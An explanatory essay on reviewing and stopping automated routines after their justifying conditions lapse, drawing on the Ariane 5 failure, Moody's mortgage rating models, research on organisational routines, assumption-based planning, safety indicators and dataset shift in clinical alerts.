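# Scheduled review and interruption of automated routines whose justifying conditions have changed

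## Automated routines and the conditions that justify them

An automated routine is a procedure that repeats or continues without a fresh human decision each time. Examples include standing bank payments, drug alerts on a hospital's computers and the code that calculates a welfare benefit every month. The reasons for setting up a routine depend on facts that can change while it keeps running. Organisations and engineers use scheduled review and interruption to look for routines whose circumstances have changed, and to change or stop them. An official inquiry into the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket reconstructed in detail how one routine kept running after it had stopped serving its purpose.

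### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European Space Agency (ESA) launched Ariane 5 for the first time. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. It was carrying the four Cluster science satellites, worth more than $500 million according to the journalist Furniss. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software that was serving no purpose when it failed.

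The software belonged to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way the rocket points and how it is moving. The unit sends its measurements to the main on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Before launch, the unit's alignment function uses gravity to work out which way is down and the Earth's rotation to work out which way is north. The calculation assumes the rocket is still and at a known place. After liftoff this assumption is false, so the function treats real movement as sensor error.

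Engineers had written the software for an older rocket, Ariane 4, where they had a reason to let alignment continue briefly after liftoff. The unit went into flight mode 9 seconds before ignition, and about 4 seconds later the launcher began steps that take several hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two moments, they could still use a short launch window, provided they did not have to align the unit from scratch, which takes 45 minutes or more. The designers therefore kept the function running for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back full control. This precaution was useful once, on Flight 33 in 1989. On every normal launch, the function ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight, where it served no purpose but did no harm.

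The requirement does not apply to Ariane 5, which has a different preparation sequence. The project kept the function anyway "for commonality reasons". The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumed this was because nobody thought it wise to alter software that had worked well.

While it ran, the function calculated a quantity called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4 did, and 36.7 seconds after the ignition command the number exceeded that range. The project partners had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's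 workload under 80 per cent and believed that physical limits or a wide margin made those three safe, which was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4.

The failed conversion led to the loss of the rocket because the specification required the unit to respond to any software exception (an operation the program cannot complete) by reporting it, storing the details and shutting down its processor. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, when a second unit is ready to take over. Here the second unit was running identical software on the same flight, and it had stopped about 0.05 seconds before the active unit did. The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic pattern, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, and the boosters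 began to tear away. This triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed.

### Lapsed, broken or never justified

A *justifying condition* is a fact about the world, the law or the organisation that must hold for a routine to be worth running. The alignment function had at least three. First, it had to be able to rescue the countdown after a late halt, or running it had no benefit. Second, the rocket had to be standing still, or the results were meaningless. Third, horizontal velocity had to stay low, or the conversion would fail. Every Ariane 4 flight broke the second condition, but this did no harm because horizontal velocity stayed low. On Ariane 5, the function no longer had any benefit, and horizontal velocity was no longer low enough to be safe. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) calls the velocity problem a "Horning failure", in which an assumption about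 a program's physical surroundings conflicts with a fact about its actual surroundings.

A *lapsed routine* is a routine still running after a condition that justified it has ceased to hold. The term can be applied to the Ariane 5 routine, even though the condition about late halts never held on that rocket, because the software was carried over from Ariane 4. The project seems to have kept it because of its good record there.

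A lapsed routine differs from a malfunction, in which a routine departs from its design. The safety engineer Leveson argues in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that in most accidents involving software, the software does exactly what its designers intended, but the designers had misunderstood what would be safe. Monitoring for faults is little help in such cases because the routine still matches its specification, and repair does not help if the routine should not be running.

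Flight 501 is a mixed case, because the function had outlived its purpose and also contained an unprotected conversion, which is a defect on almost any reading. The inquiry blamed "specification and design errors". Either checking the size of the number or switching the function off at lift-off would have prevented the failure. The check would have left a useless function running harmlessly, while the switch-off would have left the defect in the code but kept it from taking effect.

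Leveson describes a second, similar loss. Engineers included a filter for roll-rate data early in the design of the first Milstar, an American satellite. The manufacturer later found the filter unnecessary, but the project kept it for "consistency". In April 1999, a wrong constant that an engineer had entered for the filter made the upper stage of a Titan rocket lose roll control, which left a Milstar in a useless orbit. The constant was an ordinary mistake that could do this damage only because the unneeded filter was still in place.

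Other routines never had a good justification. Leveson suspects that the alignment feature was one of them even on Ariane 4, where it was convenient but not required, and she criticises the inquiry for not asking whether the older rocket should have had it. The feature rescued a launch in 1989, but one case is weak evidence either way. If she is right, the mistake was approving the feature in the first place, and a later review could at best have corrected it late.

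In *Ariane 5*, the requirements engineer Nuseibeh (1997) collected his profession's explanations for the failure. Programmers, for example, blamed the conversion, designers the shutdown rule, and testers the tests. He thought all the explanations were valid and added that the decision to leave the variable unprotected was correct when the partners made it but became wrong when the requirements changed, and nobody went back to it. This is slightly generous to the partners, because the inquiry found that even at the time they had not fully analysed what values the variable could take after lift-off. They were right about Ariane 4 without having quite established why, which made it harder for anyone later to notice that the reasons no longer applied.

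### The parts of a checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a planned point at which someone or something decides whether a routine continues, changes or stops. A complete one has six parts, which come into play in this order:

1. **A record of conditions.** Someone writes down what the routine depends on, in a place where a later reviewer will find it.
2. **A date or a trigger.** A *trigger* is a measured change or an event that calls for a review before its scheduled date.
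3. **A review.** Someone, or some device, compares the recorded conditions with the present facts.
4. **A decision.** A person with authority, or a rule that such a person has approved, settles whether the routine goes on.
5. **A stop.** There has to be a working means of halting the routine, preferably without halting anything else.
6. **A fallback.** This is whatever does the work once the routine has stopped, or the safe state that then holds.

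A routine also needs an *owner*, the named person or unit responsible for it and for its review. Reviewers need to examine the case for continuing the routine. Approving continuation without doing so is *rubber-stamping*, which can leave the same signatures and dates as a careful review.

### Three ways to start a checkpoint

A *scheduled review* takes place on a set date whether or not anything seems wrong. Repeat prescriptions in Britain, which let a patient obtain the same medicine again without a full consultation each time, work this way. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, states in *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* that a doctor should agree a review date with the patient and must record the reasons for prescribing on repeat. The doctor should also explain what to do if side effects appear sooner,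 so that a problem can prompt action without waiting for the review. Scheduled reviews can catch changes nobody thought to measure, but a change that comes the day after one review may go unnoticed until the next.

A detected change can also start a checkpoint. Florida's statute *Water conservation; automatic sprinkler systems* (Florida Senate, 2011) requires anyone who buys and installs an automatic lawn sprinkler system to install, maintain and operate technology that "inhibits or interrupts operation" when there is already enough moisture. The justifying condition is dry ground, which a device can check without a person. This works well when somebody knows in advance which condition matters and can measure it. But if the householder replaces the lawn with gravel, a moisture sensor will still let the sprinklers run in every dry spell. *Drift* is gradual change, after somebody approves a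 routine, in its inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. It is harder to detect than rain, and detecting it usually takes statistical comparison over time.

Under *expiry by default*, a routine stops at a set time unless someone renews it. The US Postal Service normally forwards mail to a new address for 12 months, according to the USPS's *Standard Forward Mail & Change of Address*. It emails a reminder when one month is left, and the customer can pay for 6, 12 or 18 more months. The fallback after forwarding ends is to return each item to its sender for six months, with a label giving the new address. *Renewal* extends an expiring routine, with or without a real re-examination. Postal customers can renew by paying, without being asked whether they still need the service. Sunset clauses apply expiry by default to statutes.

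These arrangements differ most when everyone forgets about them. A moisture sensor that fails unnoticed may leave the sprinklers running. A forgotten forwarding order ends, which is safer if the customer no longer needs it but inconvenient otherwise. After a missed medication review, a prescription may continue or stop, depending on the surgery. Patients at Dorema Surgery, a Scottish practice, should arrange a review every year. The surgery's *Medication reviews* (2025) warns that they may need one before their next prescription, so the review date works partly like an expiry date.

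### What was missing on Ariane 5

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board praised the Ariane 5 programme's documentation and noted that its reviews had dealt with thousands of problems. But the source code gave no reason for leaving the horizontal bias unprotected, and among so many documents the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The unit's specification did not state the limits on its use either. The assumption could have been recorded very briefly. *The Ariane 5 explosion as seen by a software engineer* states it as a precondition above the line of code that does the conversion: the number must lie between −32,768 and 32,767.

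A new rocket is a clear trigger for review, but somebody still has to compare the new flight path with the old assumptions. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Leveson calls this a "very strange decision" and notes that the inquiry gave no reason for it.

The reviews and tests before the Ariane 501 flight also missed the problem. Engineers first planned to include the real inertial units in full flight simulations, but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified and partly because artificial signals would not be precise enough. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still judged the omission a definite risk. After the accident, simulations using the actual trajectory reproduced the failure, so the programme could have found the problem on the ground. The Board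 advised that future reviews should "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made".

There was a decision of sorts, made under a policy that required people to justify changes to the software. Leveson grants that this policy makes sense, since people who alter working software often introduce errors. But she argues that running an unneeded function is also risky, and that the projects she studied did not adequately weigh the two risks against each other.

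The alignment function did have a time limit, set to switch it off 50 seconds after flight mode began, a figure taken from Ariane 4's countdown. On Flight 501, flight mode began 3 seconds before the ignition command, so the timer would have run out 47 seconds after that command, about ten seconds too late. The function needed no fallback because nothing in flight depended on it, but the inertial unit as a whole did need one, and the prescribed response to an error was to shut down the whole unit. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board pointed out that the computers could instead have continued to supply their best estimates.

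Responsibility for the software was also unclear. Partners at several contractual levels had jointly chosen which variables to protect. De Dalmau and Gigou explain in *Ariane-5*, ESA's own follow-up, that the programme had treated each piece of equipment as a single item and had not studied the software inside it in the same detail. ESA therefore made one existing partner, the Industrial Architect, responsible for software across the launcher. By early 1997 engineers had rewritten the inertial unit's code so that alignment no longer ran in flight, removed every other function the flight did not use, and made the unit hold its last valid values if a processor shut down. The inquiry's first recommendation was broader than the repair: "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". This requires anyone who wants to keep a function running to show why it is needed.

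## Why routines keep running after their reasons have gone

The Ariane 5 project apparently kept its alignment function because the software had worked well on Ariane 4. Management researchers have studied this kind of persistence for decades, mostly in routines that people carry out themselves. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) define an organisational routine as a recurring pattern of behaviour by several members performing the organisation's tasks. Automated routines need fewer people, but people still design them, supply their data and act on the results, so much of this research applies to them too.

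### Habit and past success

In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, Feldman and Pentland distinguish two aspects of a routine. The *ostensive* aspect is the general pattern people have in mind when they talk about "the hiring process". The *performative* aspect is what particular people do at particular times and places. Over time, the two can come to differ. If a clerk improvises to handle an odd case and colleagues copy the improvisation, the general pattern changes too. Feldman and Pentland therefore argue that routines produce change as well as stability.

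Software has less room to adapt than a human routine does. People can make small departures from a routine when they meet an odd case, and the routine might adapt through them, but a program handles the case exactly as its code prescribes. A reviewer who reads only the written procedure has examined the idea of the routine but not how it is carried out.

Human routines can also be hard to change. *The Microevolution of Routines* reports an experiment in which three-person groups developed ways of solving problems, used them consistently and retained them. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people develop interlocking ways of doing a task. The two researchers argue that people hold such routines in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which is fairly automatic and hard to put into words. If so, the people who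 run a routine may not be able to say reliably what it depends on.

In a 1990 paper on habitual routines in groups, Gersick and Hackman proposed that a group may need an interruption before it will break a habit. Zellmer-Bruhn, in *Interruptive Events and Team Knowledge Acquisition*, lists the events they had in mind: encountering something new, failing, reaching a milestone, receiving outside help, and changes in the group's structure, task or authority. The condition that justified a routine can lapse without causing any of these. Nothing failed on Ariane 4 when the alignment function kept running after liftoff, and a group's members may likewise see nothing that would make them reconsider their routine.

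Past success makes outdated routines more likely to persist. Levitt and March (1988) described *competency traps*, in which the skills that once brought an organisation good results hinder its response to new circumstances. An organisation can fall into this trap even when it is trying hard to change. In *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser cite the tyre maker Firestone, which invested heavily in the new radial technology but kept processes built around its earlier success, and got inferior results. They themselves studied a firm that kept rebuilding the tool it used to follow changes in its market.

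### Moody's mortgage ratings, 2000 to 2007

Omidvar and colleagues examined how Moody's, one of the three largest American credit rating agencies, rated residential mortgage-backed securities. Investors use Moody's grades, which run from AAA down to C, to judge how risky a security is. To create a mortgage-backed security, a company pools thousands of home loans and sells investors the right to the repayments, usually in slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA grade even if some borrowers default.

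For each security, the issuer sent Moody's a spreadsheet of the loans. An analyst ran the figures through a model, which estimated the likely losses and how much protection the top tranche needed for a AAA rating. A committee then discussed the case and voted. People therefore made a new decision about each security, but the model's assumptions carried over from one to the next.

Omidvar and colleagues drew mostly on investigations of the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had published a 662-page report and interviewed 19 current or former Moody's employees for 90 to 180 minutes each. Omidvar and colleagues combined the report and interviews with a Senate report of similar length, more than 600 pages of internal documents and emails, and press coverage. They built a timeline of changes in the market and in the models, then coded the material for recurring patterns.

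The mortgage market changed substantially between 1996 and 2007. In 1999 Congress repealed the Glass-Steagall Act, which had kept commercial and investment banking apart, and investment banks began to make home loans. The market for subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit, grew from $70 billion in 1996 to $520 billion in 2004. The share of mortgages with little or no documentation rose from under 2 per cent in the late 1990s to over 27 per cent in 2004–2007. Lenders also sold more of their loans instead of keeping them.

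Moody's responded with two new models:

| Model | Introduced | Main data | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-based model | 1996 | Loan pools from 1987–1992, with supplementary industry data | Default estimates for individual loans, which an analyst converted into losses for the pool |
| M3 | 2003 | More than 500,000 large loans to borrowers with good credit | Simulation of each pool under 1,250 economic scenarios |
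| M3 Subprime | 2006 | About 2 million subprime loans over ten years | Settings for subprime loans, on top of M3's simulation engine |

In July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities issued the year before. Three months later it downgraded another 2,506 tranches, worth $33.4 billion. According to Omidvar and colleagues, by mid-2008 it had downgraded 83 per cent of its AAA-rated mortgage tranches. They call the underlying problem *dynamic inertia*, in which an organisation responds to changes around it but doesn't change enough to matter, and they attribute it to four mechanisms.

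*Bounded retheorization* means making small changes to a model after a large change in the world. In both new models, Moody's kept the existing links between house prices in each state and the chance of default, and did not consider a large nationwide change in prices. It also combined curves from the history of prime loans, which go to safer borrowers, to estimate how losses on subprime loans would build up. A chief credit officer later testified that years of success may have led managers to "merely fine-tune the existing system", which closely fits the standard description of a competency trap.

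In *sedimentation of assumptions*, people notice that conditions have changed but go on using the same kinds of data in the same way. Moody's had relied since 1996 on FICO scores, a standard American measure of a borrower's creditworthiness, and still treated them as the main predictor of default when it built M3. By then borrowers had learned to game their scores. Moody's also went on trusting the loan data that issuers supplied, even as lenders asked borrowers for less proof of income. One employee recalled a feeling before 2007 that Moody's did not need the results of independent checks on the loans. Another sat on a senior credit committee whose agenda never included the decline in lending standards.

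The third mechanism, *simulation of the unknown future*, is relying on a model to anticipate changes that it was not built to include. M3's scenarios varied unemployment, inflation, house prices and other factors. Staff bought new economic data every quarter as the starting point. The first two periods of each simulated path drew on real figures, and each later period drew on the simulated ones before it. The method therefore extended past patterns, and the historical data Moody's used contained house price falls in individual states but none nationwide. Even the harshest scenarios were milder than the national fall that followed, which Omidvar and colleagues put variously at 30 to nearly 40 per cent.

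M3 Subprime used the same engine as the first model. One of its developers explained that unemployment in Texas, for example, should not depend on the kind of mortgage being analyzed. This was sensible up to a point, but it meant that the second model also had any gap in the first model's range of futures. The same developer had warned in a 2006 email that leaving the simulation unfixed would cause a growing number of inconsistencies.

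*Specialized compartmentalization* is the division of a routine among experts who each look after one part. At Moody's, mathematicians built the simulation, analysts set many of the other values by judgement, and committees decided how much weight to give the output. Nobody was responsible for the whole. When analysts thought predicted losses were too low, they adjusted another setting, such as the rate at which borrowers repaid early, until the predicted losses rose. In 2007 the developer complained that the growing pile of special rules was producing models that "ape analysts' expectations". Such models cannot reveal risks that analysts do not already expect. Committees also differed in how much extra protection they wanted before raising a bond to AAA, with requirements ranging from 10 per cent to a third of the bond's size, according to another 2007 email.

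Omidvar and colleagues stress that Moody's model was "anything but rigid". An auditor looking for signs of review would have found two new models in about four years, new data every quarter and a committee vote on every security. The staff did real and sometimes difficult work, but most of it improved the model's precision and speed, and little of it tested whether the model's premises still held. Activity at a checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that anyone has re-examined the routine. A better test is whether the reviewers can name the assumptions they checked and the facts they checked them against.

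Omidvar and colleagues studied a single case, which they chose because the failure was extreme. They do not compare Moody's with a firm that made similar small revisions and avoided disaster, so it is hard to know how often the four mechanisms lead to one. Hindsight also affects what counts as a minor revision, since M3 was a considerable technical advance on the 1996 model. And Moody's had a commercial reason to carry on, because a growing market meant more securities to rate. The study cannot clearly separate staff who failed to see the problem from staff who benefited from not looking. A better list of assumptions would help the first group but might do nothing for the second.

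### What automation adds

Some of the pressures that expose a pointless human routine, such as complaints, disappear when software takes it over. A team developer told Zellmer-Bruhn about service engineers who had to file an electronic report after each job and objected that this took up their evenings. Their complaints led the company to investigate, and it found that many engineers were writing the whole report at home because that was the only practical place to send it from. A few had found that they could write it at the customer's site and only upload it at home, which took minutes. A program can repeat a wasted step every night for years without inconveniencing anyone who might complain.

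Automated routines can also keep running after the people who understand them have moved to other jobs. Somebody has to perform a manual routine, so at least one person knows it exists, but a scheduled program needs only a working computer and will keep running even if nobody has taken over responsibility for it. Its code may show what it does but not why, as happened with the unprotected conversion on Ariane 5.

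Routines also persist because their output is the default, the result that takes effect unless somebody intervenes. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) examines public bodies that use software to make or inform official decisions. Officials who are allowed to overrule the software often have reasons not to. They may have targets for the number of cases they process, know too little about the system to challenge it, or defer to what looks like objective mathematics, a tendency related to automation bias. Departing from the coded rule also typically takes an extra step, such as writing a justification.

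Smuha grants that this extra step can deter officials from acting illegally or corruptly. It becomes a problem when the coded rule no longer fits. Belgian migration law, for example, lets migrants apply for a residence permit from within the country in "exceptional circumstances", a phrase legislators left open so that officials could respond to unforeseen situations. If a programmer turned the phrase into a list, the system would apply the interpretation that held when the programmer wrote the list. An official working from the statute can recognise a new kind of emergency without an amendment to the law, but one working from the list has to notice that it is out of date and then make the effort to override it.

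A real system in Indiana had some of the rigidity of Smuha's hypothetical Belgian one. In 2006, the state launched a plan to outsource and automate eligibility checks for several welfare programmes. The new rules treated almost any departure from the application process, even a missed phone call, as a refusal to cooperate, and the applicant lost the benefit. Caseworkers could not easily correct this. A caseworker who saw that a once-reasonable rule had become obsolete would face the same obstacle, although Indiana's rules were bad from the start.

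### Evidence that interruptions make groups rethink

If groups carry on until something stops them, a planned interruption might help. In *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, Gersick (1988) followed eight project groups from first meeting to last. They included student teams, bankers designing a new type of account and hospital managers planning a staff retreat, and their projects lasted from a week to six months. Gersick worked from transcripts of every meeting, developing her explanation on the first four groups and refining it on four more from different settings.

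Each group settled on an approach at its first meeting, sometimes within a minute, and kept to it for about half the time it had. It then changed its approach abruptly, rather than passing gradually through a fixed series of stages as standard theories predicted. Seven of the eight groups carried their new plans through to the end. The bankers' turning point came on day 17 of 34, and one student team's came on day 6 of 11, when it accepted the professor's definition of an assignment it had redefined at the start.

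At first the hospital managers thought that the retreat should be about trust and that they should run it themselves. They made no progress for almost six of their twelve weeks. In the sixth week they dropped both ideas, decided to hire a consultant and settled the programme in a single meeting. Their new theme, the awkward position of middle managers, had come up at the first meeting, but they could not use it then because it did not fit the original plan.

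Gersick compares the midpoint to an alarm clock. Members became aware of how much time was left, compared their position with where they needed to be, and looked for a new approach. Between these moments, outside information did not lead them to change course fundamentally. This suggests that a date can make people use information they already have, which supports scheduled reviews more than arrangements that depend on somebody reacting to bad news when it arrives.

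But the alarm only gave the groups an opportunity to change. One group was still divided at its midpoint, and its leader picked a plan and dissolved the group. Gersick presents her model as provisional, and one person did all the analysis. The model should apply only to groups that have a deadline and some freedom to change how they work. A monthly benefit calculation has no deadline, and so no midpoint. A review date would have to serve as an artificial alarm, and people may find it easier to ignore than a project that is visibly running out of time.

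Zellmer-Bruhn describes three studies by Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), who found that people adapted their routines just after installing a new technology and then left them alone until some later event interrupted the work. In her own study, she sent surveys about a single month to 158 teams, mostly in sales and service, at three pharmaceutical and medical products firms, and analysed the 90 teams from which at least two members replied. She asked about 13 kinds of interruption, such as losing a member, holding a formal planning session, getting new tools or going through a restructuring. She also asked how hard the team had looked for better practices elsewhere and whether it had adopted any.

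Teams reported an average of 2.7 kinds of interruption, and an average of 24 per cent of a team's members said their team had adopted an outside practice. Each additional kind of interruption was associated with an increase of about 6 percentage points in that share, after Zellmer-Bruhn controlled for team size, team age, contact with other teams and firm differences. The increase fell to about 4 points when she also controlled for the effort spent searching. Interruptions therefore seem to work partly by prompting a search and partly in a more direct way, perhaps because a pause lets people notice a practice they were not looking for.

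In an exploratory part of the survey analysis, teams' searching and adoption varied with the kind of interruption. Teams searched harder in months with a planning session or similar redirection, the survey's closest equivalent to a scheduled review, but they did not adopt detectably more. They searched less when technology or tasks changed. They adopted less when there were events that members called unusually disruptive, possibly because they were too busy coping. A crisis may therefore be a poor time to reconsider a routine, even if it is when people most want to.

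These results are weaker evidence for checkpoints than they first appear. The same people reported both the interruptions and the adoptions for the same month, so the survey cannot establish which caused which. Only 26 per cent of individuals replied. Zellmer-Bruhn did not measure whether the teams performed better afterwards, and a team can adopt a new practice without dropping an old one that has lost its purpose.

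### The case for leaving routines alone

Most routines should keep running most of the time. Becker et al. (2008) point out that routines are important to an organisation's memory and learning, and that this learning makes it more efficient. Routines save people from having to work out what to do each time, and let colleagues predict what others will do. If hospital staff had to check every morning whether each drug alert was still justified, they would have little time left for patients.

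Interruptions also have drawbacks. Earlier research that Zellmer-Bruhn reviews links them to stress, overload, slower work and more errors. She also cites a 1992 study by Ancona and Caldwell in which teams that kept scouting for information and possibilities over a long period performed worse than teams that did so only early in a project. Gersick's groups may also have benefited from the periods when they stuck to a plan. Working on a first plan exposed flaws that nobody could see while it was only an idea, and after the midpoint the groups kept to the new plan long enough to finish.

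Yi, Knudsen and Becker (2016), in *Inertia in Routines*, argue that slowness to change can help an organisation adapt. Their mathematical model represents an organisation as a set of interdependent routines. When individual routines change slowly, the organisation may make its changes in a different order and so try combinations it would otherwise have missed, some of which turn out to be useful. This is a reasonable warning against treating every old routine as a fault. But the result is theoretical and concerns whole organisations, and the people who gain may not be the people harmed by a particular outdated routine. For example, a family that loses its benefit because of an obsolete rule gains little if the agency becomes more adaptable.

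## Recording the conditions and detecting when they change

A reviewer can check a routine's justifying conditions only if someone has stated them. Moody's bought new economic data every quarter, but new data are of limited use to people who do not know which belief to test with them.

### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for listing such beliefs while helping the US Army plan as much as 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. It counts an assumption as important if the organisation would have to make significant changes should the assertion prove false. The definition covers operations as well as plans, so it fits a routine that is already running.

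Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the five steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant's patio:

1. List the assumptions, such as a free table, a willing companion and dry weather.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both *load-bearing*, meaning that the plan's success rests heavily on them, and *vulnerable*, meaning that future events could overturn them.
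3. Choose *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. A forecast of rain is one.
4. Take *shaping actions* to help an assumption hold, such as booking the table.
5. Take *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbour in advance for the loan of a car.

For an automated routine, the load-bearing assumptions are its justifying conditions, a signpost is a trigger, and arranging a fallback is a hedging action.

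Good signposts are hard to find because they have to be unambiguous. One assumption in the Army exercise was that the United States would keep acting as the world's policeman. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict instead, that would be some evidence against the assumption. But Dewar and colleagues thought that even seven such interventions in a row would not settle the matter, so somebody has to judge how much evidence is enough.

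They contrast this with a case at the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform for a North Atlantic gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the oil and gas market to 35 per cent, which might end if relations with Moscow improved. Shell's planners therefore named in advance some people who might lead a Soviet reform, including the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. This event was easy to recognise because the planners had already decided what it would mean.

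The evidence that the method works comes mostly from the people who developed it. Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises it has prevented, but he reports that a typical application finds one or two important assumptions that the planners had missed. Somebody still has to act on those assumptions. In late 2000, he and his colleagues pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had properly done so.

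Dewar also describes how an organisation can lose sight of assumptions it once stated openly. After a plan succeeds, its assumptions become part of standard procedures and the organisation's culture, and may be impossible to challenge because everyone accepts them. The same can happen to a routine's justification, so there is reason to write the record when people approve the routine, while they still remember why they want it.

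### Leveson's leading indicators

Leveson, the safety engineer who criticised the Ariane 5 inquiry, has adapted RAND's method to engineering. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that someone must act to prevent an accident. Her main example of what happens without such indicators is the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany.

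Both aircraft were in airspace handled by a Swiss control centre. Airliners carry a device called TCAS, which detects other aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. Its designers knew that TCAS and a controller on the ground might give opposite instructions, and they assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would follow TCAS, and that airlines would train them to do so. These conditions could lapse without TCAS malfunctioning. The Swiss centre had for some time been leaving one controller in charge at night, and the airline concerned had long failed to give that training. Apparently nobody was assigned to check the training, or whoever was assigned was not doing it.

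Leveson wants every indicator to come with a statement of the assumption it concerns, how and when to check it, and what to do if the assumption has failed. Someone must also be responsible for the checking, and she suggests choosing a person independent of the project's managers. She advises organisations to agree on the response before anything goes wrong, because people under pressure tend to explain away bad news.

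Leveson decides which assumptions deserve an indicator by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She does not try to estimate the probability, because such estimates have a poor record. Boeing assumed that a certain failure of the 787's lithium-ion batteries would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000. Her approach catches more dangers but produces a longer list, and a long list can be useless. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the shuttle programme, none of which helped to predict the accident.

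There is a little evidence that deriving indicators from assumptions finds warning signs that experience misses. Leveson describes how Dokas and colleagues applied a related method to a drinking-water plant. They identified 43 warning signs, only 6 of which the operators were already using. The plant's management and staff thought 14 of the 43 important enough to add to their safety system. Leveson does not report whether the additions prevented any accidents.

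Staff can also defeat an indicator by adjusting it. At the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep a toxic chemical cool. When someone turned the unit off, probably to save money, staff raised the alarm's temperature threshold to match. This removed the chance of an early warning before the 1984 gas release. A record should therefore include the reason for each threshold, so that anyone who wants to change it has to address that reason first.

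### A record for one hospital alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient seems to be developing it. A record for such an alert at an imaginary hospital might begin like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Prompt a nurse to check for bacterial sepsis sooner than ordinary rounds would |
| Owner | The physician who leads the sepsis team, by name |
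| Next review | 1 June 2027, or sooner if an indicator calls for it |
| Fallback | Nurses screen patients by hand whenever they take routine observations |

The justifying conditions need a table of their own, in the form Leveson recommends:

| Condition | Indicator | Who watches it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signs that set off the alert usually point to bacterial infection | Share of inpatients with an alert each day, normally about 9 per cent | Data analyst | Owner reviews the alert if the share stays above 12 per cent for a week |
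| Laboratory tests, diagnosis codes and record software work as they did when developers built the model | Advance notice of any change | IT manager | Test the model on the new data before the change |
| A nurse is free to respond | Typical time from alert to bedside check | Ward manager | Add staff or send fewer alerts |
| The alert finds cases that staff would otherwise miss | Twice-yearly reading of a random sample of charts, with and without alerts | Audit nurse | Stop the alert if it adds nothing |
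| An alert leads to the right treatment | Notice of any change to the hospital's sepsis guideline | Guideline committee | Revise or stop the alert before the new guideline takes effect |

A computer can collect the patient share and the response time, but the other indicators depend on people sending a notice or reading charts. Dewar suggests presenting such a list with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because a newcomer may then add one that seemed too obvious to write down.

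*Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives examples of why the condition about tests, codes and software matters. Older versions of a blood test for troponin were positive almost only after a heart attack, whereas newer, more sensitive versions are positive in a variety of medical conditions. When American health care moved to a new edition of its diagnosis codes, the apparent frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20 per cent. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital switched record software, because the new program stored the same measurements slightly differently. Such changes make ideal signposts because somebody at the hospital usually knows about them months ahead.

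### Changes in inputs and changes in meaning

Nobody will warn the hospital about every change, so staff also need to look for changes in the data. Two kinds matter, and they call for different measurements. Call the information that a routine receives about a case *x*, and the correct output *y*. For a sepsis alert, *x* includes the patient's temperature and test results, and *y* is whether the patient has sepsis. Probability theory splits the overall pattern of cases into two factors:

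P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Statisticians often call a change in inputs *covariate shift*. It alters P(x), how common each kind of patient is. A change in the input-output relation, often called *concept drift*, alters P(y | x), the chance that a patient with given signs has sepsis. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) use *dataset shift* for any mismatch between development data and current data that makes a machine-learning system perform worse, and they trace it to changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in people's behaviour.

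Either kind of change can occur alone. Suppose 30 of a hospital's 100 patients have a fever and 6 of those 30 have bacterial sepsis. If a virus spreads while other infections decline, there may still be 30 patients with a fever, of whom only 2 have sepsis. The inputs look the same, but a patient with a fever is now less likely to have sepsis. Conversely, a hospital might admit many more elderly patients while the model still classifies each of them correctly.

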